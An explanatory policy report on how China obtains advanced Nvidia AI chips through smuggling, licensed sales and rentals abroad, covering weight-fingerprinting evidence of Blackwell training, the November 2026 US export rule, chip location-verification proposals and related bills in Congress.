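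A company that can lawfully rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less reason to pay smugglers for them, but it risks losing access whenever Washington changes the rules. By early August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff had begun listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. It was unclear whether the agency had the power to stop the rentals, because it built its authority around the movement of physical goods, as Stanciuc explains in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (2026). By November, Chinese companies were hurrying to rent capacity abroad because they expected tighter rules, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. New restrictions on renting could make smuggled chips more valuable.

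### Licensed chips and Chinese-made chips

China also gets computing power from chips that Nvidia sells it with US permission. Before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count.

Licensed H200s could have added far more. The House committee cited reports that over 400,000 could reach China's leading AI companies after Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales suggest that it shipped more, since they reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter, enough for about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Both figures may be right, because many H200s were stuck in Hong Kong.

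Smugglers may have brought more than twice as much computing power into China in 2025 as Huawei produced. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling that year is 480,000 H100-equivalents. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and the House committee describes Huawei's leading chip as comparable to the H100. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

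Even Chinese-designed chips have depended on foreign factories. According to the House committee, TSMC made nearly three million components that ended up in Huawei's AI processors after another Chinese company ordered them as its own. Counts of smuggled Nvidia chips also exclude these components.

| Source of computing power | Rough size | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Through 2025 |
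| Lawfully imported H20s | 220,000 H100-equivalents | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Licensed H200s in mainland China | About 40,000 chips | December 2025 to November 2026 |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents | 2026 |
| Huawei chips | At most about 200,000 chips | 2025 |

The periods differ, so the rows cannot simply be added together.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models

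A different kind of evidence comes from the AI models themselves. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on November 12, 2026, Will DePue found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation.

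The method looks for traces of the random-looking numbers that developers fill a neural network with before training. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. A GPU divides this work among its processor cores, so the core count affects where each number goes. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced those traces. Two of the models matched chips with 148 cores, the B200 or B300, and four matched chips with 152, the GB200 or GB300.

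With so many combinations, some will match by accident. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Specially configured AMD chips, which are also restricted for China, could produce the same pattern, but DePue ruled them out for one model and considers them very unlikely for the other five.

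The match shows that a model's starting numbers were created on a Blackwell chip, but a company could in principle then train the model on something else. There is little obvious reason to do so, and DePue treats the match as evidence of Blackwell training, not proof.

Hopper matches reveal much less about export controls than Blackwell matches do, because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same traces and Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until October 2023. The newest models DePue could test from Alibaba, Tencent and three other companies all matched Hopper. Nobody has reported a US license to export Blackwell chips to China, so a developer whose model matches Blackwell either used the chips abroad, probably by renting them, or used chips that were in China without permission.

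The size of the training runs does not show whether they used smuggled chips or chips in a lawful data center. DePue estimates that each run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The best estimates total between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, equivalent to at most about 23,000 H100s. If Epoch AI's range is right, smugglers could have supplied several times that many. A single lawful data center could also have supplied enough, since ByteDance's reported deployment in Malaysia has about four times as many chips as the upper total of 9,250.

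Other evidence about the location is contradictory. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 chips in Thailand to get around US controls. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes turning technology and trade into political tools. According to Chinese financing filings reported by Bloomberg and cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. DePue's result for Kimi K3 fits both accounts, because a GB300 leaves the same traces in Thailand as in China.

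## Responses from the press, Nvidia and governments

*Covert Compute* got little press coverage, and one headline gave a figure far larger than what C4ADS had traced to China. Tom's Hardware covered the report on September 17, eight days after its release, under the headline *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026). C4ADS's university and shipment findings total about $15 million. Its only figure in the billions is $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports into Southeast Asia, and C4ADS did not show that any of those chips went on to China.

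C4ADS made the mistake easy to make, because the opening lines of its report list the ownership of "a $4.6B chip importer" among the "active pathways" to China. The headline may still be right about smuggling as a whole. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which would be worth about $20 billion at $30,000 per H100. That estimate comes from a simulation, not from C4ADS's records.

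Nvidia, BIS, the Chinese government and members of Congress do not appear to have responded publicly to the report, and no other research group seems to have published an assessment of it. Nvidia and the Chinese Embassy had already commented on similar findings by other researchers, so they may have felt they had little to add.

C4ADS ended its summary with three recommendations: coordination between BIS and governments in the region, checks on users after a sale, and continued compliance work by companies. There has been action on all three, but probably not because of the report. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was already studying how Chinese companies rent chips abroad by early August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to the practice. BIS's November announcement of new rules does not mention C4ADS.

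### Coordination with regional governments

American officials have already worked with governments in the region on individual cases, including a joint visit to Megaspeed in June 2025. But the cooperation has had gaps. For example, Singapore received little help with its questions about Super Micro.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in its new rule that it would monitor "countries that tolerate evasion". Such countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system, and BIS could put individual companies there on the Entity List.

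This falls short of the "sustained coordination" that C4ADS asked for. A threat may persuade a reluctant government to act, but it doesn't help one that lacks trained inspectors, which Mako considers the more common problem in Southeast Asia.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the public comments on it. It has two main parts, one about who uses the chips in a data center and one about where the chips go. (The text uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, following an executive order.)

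The data center control applies worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a total of more than 12 million TPP (BIS's measure of chip speed) across all the chips involved.

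The threshold equals about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or, by Epoch AI's conversion, 300 B200s. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta would exceed it more than seven times over. Every training run in DePue's study would also exceed it, since each needed at least 500 Blackwell chips. The two servers that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented in January 2026 held a total of 16 H200s, about 2% of the threshold. The rule is therefore aimed at companies that train large models, and a small military or university project could still rent what it needs from a data center with few other Chinese customers.

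BIS counts "linked" data centers together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading chips over several buildings. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources and balance work as a single system. Splitting a training run across unlinked sites would be difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a company that only wants to run finished models could split its work much more easily.

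The rule also covers changes after a sale. If a data center in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, the operator then needs a license, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers, saying they do not pose the same security threat.

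The new rule is a large change in how BIS treats cloud computing. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that exemption but does not abolish it. Data center operators may also have to defend what they did before November 2026, because the rule includes assertions, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about the legality of earlier deployments.

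The second part requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The 12 million threshold does not apply, so a supplier needs a license even to send one server with H100s to a Malaysian hospital. Companies based in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials.

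The new list overlaps with C4ADS's three countries only in Malaysia:

| Country | Among C4ADS's 50 shipments | Country-based license for advanced chips | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes | New in November 2026 | Airport seizures; Florida case |
| Vietnam | Yes | Introduced in 2023, probably restored | AEOW/INPACT's six shipments include some from Vietnam |
| India | Yes | Not on the new list | H100 servers exported to Russia |
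| Singapore | No | New in November 2026 | Hsu's first order; Megaspeed's home |
| Thailand | No | New in November 2026 | Florida case; the Zheng and Kelly case |
| Indonesia | No | New in November 2026 | Megaspeed's data centers; INF Tech's rented chips |
| Brazil | No | New in November 2026 | None in C4ADS's findings or the main US prosecutions |

Vietnam is not on the new list, but chips bound for it should still need a license unless BIS has moved the country to another group. BIS had required licenses for Vietnam since 2023, and Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule restores earlier requirements for the country groups that those controls covered.

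India is the larger gap because a seller can still send H100s to an ordinary Indian company without a license, provided that the chips are not for a Chinese-owned buyer or a data center serving one. Sending the chips on to Hong Kong was already illegal under US law, but BIS would have no license file for the shipment to India to compare with the onward shipment. If smugglers find Malaysia harder to use, India is an obvious alternative.

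The rule changes almost nothing for the 56 university chips, because reselling them inside China already required a license. In those cases, BIS has difficulty finding the seller and trying to enforce the requirement against it from Washington.

The Bureau of Industry and Security may not have wanted the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire called that unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to publish, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). If McGuire is right, the department that resisted the rule also has to process the licenses and investigate violations.

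### Checks after the sale

C4ADS's second recommendation was "meaningful post-sale end-user verification". Officials and companies already inspected data centers, but the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case and the disputed visits to Megaspeed's data centers give reason to doubt how much those inspections established.

Investigators have also put physical trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report relayed by Windows Central. Nvidia did not seem to be directly involved. A tracker in the packaging can help investigate a single shipment, but only until somebody unpacks the server.

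The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a more permanent check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, to verify whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be hardware, software, or a periodic inspection or inventory.

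### How location verification would work

The most demanding option is a "ping", in which a computer at a known location contacts the chip and times the reply. A secure version could work as follows:

1. The computer sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered.
3. The computer measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signature.

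Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers between the two machines. A chip that responds to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore no more than 500 kilometers away, which is consistent with Johor. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond over fiber.

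A fast reply is much better evidence of location than a slow one. A smuggler cannot make a signal from Hong Kong arrive in 5 milliseconds, but an ordinary network problem could make a reply from Johor take 30. Using several computers in different places would help, and repeated tests would help separate the fixed delay caused by distance from the varying delay caused by congestion.

Such a test would have been useful in the Super Micro case, because a replica can carry a copied serial number but has no working chip to sign the message. Nvidia could also have tested Megaspeed's chips remotely, as long as they were connected and switched on.

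Checking a chip's location by ping has limits. A chip in a box or on an isolated network cannot respond, so somebody must decide how long a chip can go without responding before its owner has to explain. A smuggler who extracts the secret key from a chip in China can use it to make another machine in Malaysia respond in the chip's place. A ping also doesn't show who is using the chip, so every server in a Malaysian data center could pass even if a company in Beijing rented all of them.

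Older chips would also be difficult to track. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that software could track existing hardware, so manufacturers might not need to design new chips. But people with smuggled A100s would have a strong incentive not to install it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine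 asked for confirmation. The two positions could be consistent if Nvidia's engineers know how to build the feature but the association doubts that every chipmaker can, or that the feature will hold up against smugglers.

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, citing claims that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A law requiring location checks would give Chinese officials a real feature to complain about, and it might also deter lawful buyers in other countries.

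Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, criticizes the bill from the opposite direction. Her main objection, which can be checked against the text, is that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, and the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case make this a serious worry. She also objects to the one-year deadline, though it is a maximum and the Commerce Department could move faster.

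### The three bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, Representative Huizenga. In the committee's announcement, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, presented the bill as a way to carry out the location checks in President Trump's AI Action Plan.

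Lawmakers have grouped it with two other bills, which are less relevant to C4ADS's findings because neither would help inspectors find chips that go missing in countries such as Malaysia. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in reviewing sales of advanced chips to China, so it mainly concerns licensed exports. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and aims to bring allied countries' controls into line with American ones.

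Sponsors of all three bills have been trying to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Congress nearly always passes it, which attracts sponsors whose bills might not get a vote on their own. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported, citing several people, that the Senate version would include all three. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), so the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

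In the most recent development, on December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott for the first time backed a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. His support improved the bills' chances because his committee oversees export controls. None of the three had become law by then. Even if the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026, the Commerce Department could wait until late 2027 to require any mechanism.

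A less prominent bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, may suit the evidence better. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, and it would create a program for whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Employees and freight agents often know things that customs forms don't contain. Operation Gatekeeper depended partly on information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse.

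### Compliance by Nvidia and its partners

C4ADS's third recommendation was that companies treat compliance as "an ongoing obligation" that continues after the goods leave the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already reminded sellers of one part of this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* of May 31, 2026, which restates the 2023 headquarters rule. The restatement suggests that some sellers were still checking only the delivery address.

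The new rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether companies from China indirectly own them. C4ADS did this kind of research on Megaspeed. Checking only the buyer's address would miss the Chinese ownership of a company like RiCloud AI, which is based in San Jose but which CBS News traced to a parent in Shenzhen.

In early November, shortly before the rule, Nvidia told cloud companies abroad that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that this share is measured by revenue and quotes the complaint that the requirement "will definitely hurt business".

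Nvidia's 51% quota still allows a lot of Chinese business. A cloud company that owned 4,000 H100s, rented 49% of them to Chinese customers and charged everyone the same price would meet Nvidia's test, but the 1,960 chips rented to Chinese customers would be more than two and a half times BIS's threshold. Within two weeks, meeting the quota was no longer enough for large operators.

Nvidia then reportedly took the much more drastic step of blocking shipments of advanced AI servers to Dell and Super Micro customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told the customers about the block, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The four countries are on BIS's new list, which also includes Brazil. Nvidia declined to comment, and Dell and Super Micro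 did not respond. People familiar with the matter said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

The halt is understandable from Nvidia's side, since shipping without a required license could be a crime. But it affects honest customers as much as suspicious ones, and it does not require anyone to distinguish between them. It also does not affect chips already in the region. Anyone who wants to move those to China now has less competition from new stock.

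Cloud companies also face a 90-day deadline. An executive told the Financial Times that time was running out, but there was "no guidance on execution" and nobody knew how to apply for the license. This is also a problem for BIS, which will struggle to distinguish operators who try to comply and cannot from those who are stalling.

### The case against tighter controls

Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before, TechSpot reports. The new rule puts only part of that revenue at risk, because the subsidiary also handles some sales to Taiwan and China, and American companies with data centers in the region are exempt. Still, at this scale, a delay of a few months could cost Nvidia billions of dollars.

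Jensen Huang lobbied Trump for direct sales to China and loose controls before resigning as Nvidia's chief executive in November. The board has since reinstated him. He argued more broadly that American companies that compete abroad help hold back Chinese rivals. On this view, a Chinese developer who cannot buy or rent Nvidia chips becomes a Huawei customer, and the revenue helps Huawei make a better chip.

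The think tank IFP discusses this reasoning for the B30A, a Blackwell chip meant for China. It accepts that limited sales could, in theory, slow China's effort to replace American chips. But it suggests that Beijing may restrict imports to gain leverage in negotiations. If so, selling the better chip would give Beijing what it wants and reduce the American lead in computing power.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Sales on that scale would have added far more computing power than China could soon produce itself, regardless of how they affected Huawei's prospects.

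China's decision to restrict H200 imports after the United States allowed the sales weakens Huang's argument. Beijing evidently wants its own chip industry even when American chips are available, so selling more of them may not make China much more dependent on them. However, China's leading AI developers still rely heavily on Nvidia for training, which suggests that controls can slow them now, before domestic chips are good enough.

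Americans debating chip restrictions tend to overlook the financial costs to partner countries. Chinese demand helped pay for Southeast Asia's data center boom, especially in Malaysia and Indonesia. For example, Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Two people told the Financial Times that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and that ByteDance might withdraw. Aolani and ByteDance did not respond.

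The exemption for American companies may add to the resentment. A Malaysian cloud company needs a license to import a server that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. BIS has a security reason for the difference, since it can more easily enforce its rules against the American company, but the Malaysian company still loses business.

Supporters of the controls reply that a license requirement is not a ban. BIS reviews data center applications case by case, and customers outside China can still rent the chips. Supporters also expect location checks to help exporters, because a seller that can verify where its chips are could supply Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear of diversion. Companies that back the Chip Security Act made this argument in a June 2026 letter. Some of these companies work on tracking technology and would benefit from the law.

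Moolenaar answered the commercial argument in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), where he welcomed the November rule and said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Anyone who shares that view would accept the lost revenue and ask only whether the controls work.

On November 9, a week before BIS filed its rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. A high price suggests that the chips are hard to get, but it also increases what smugglers can earn.
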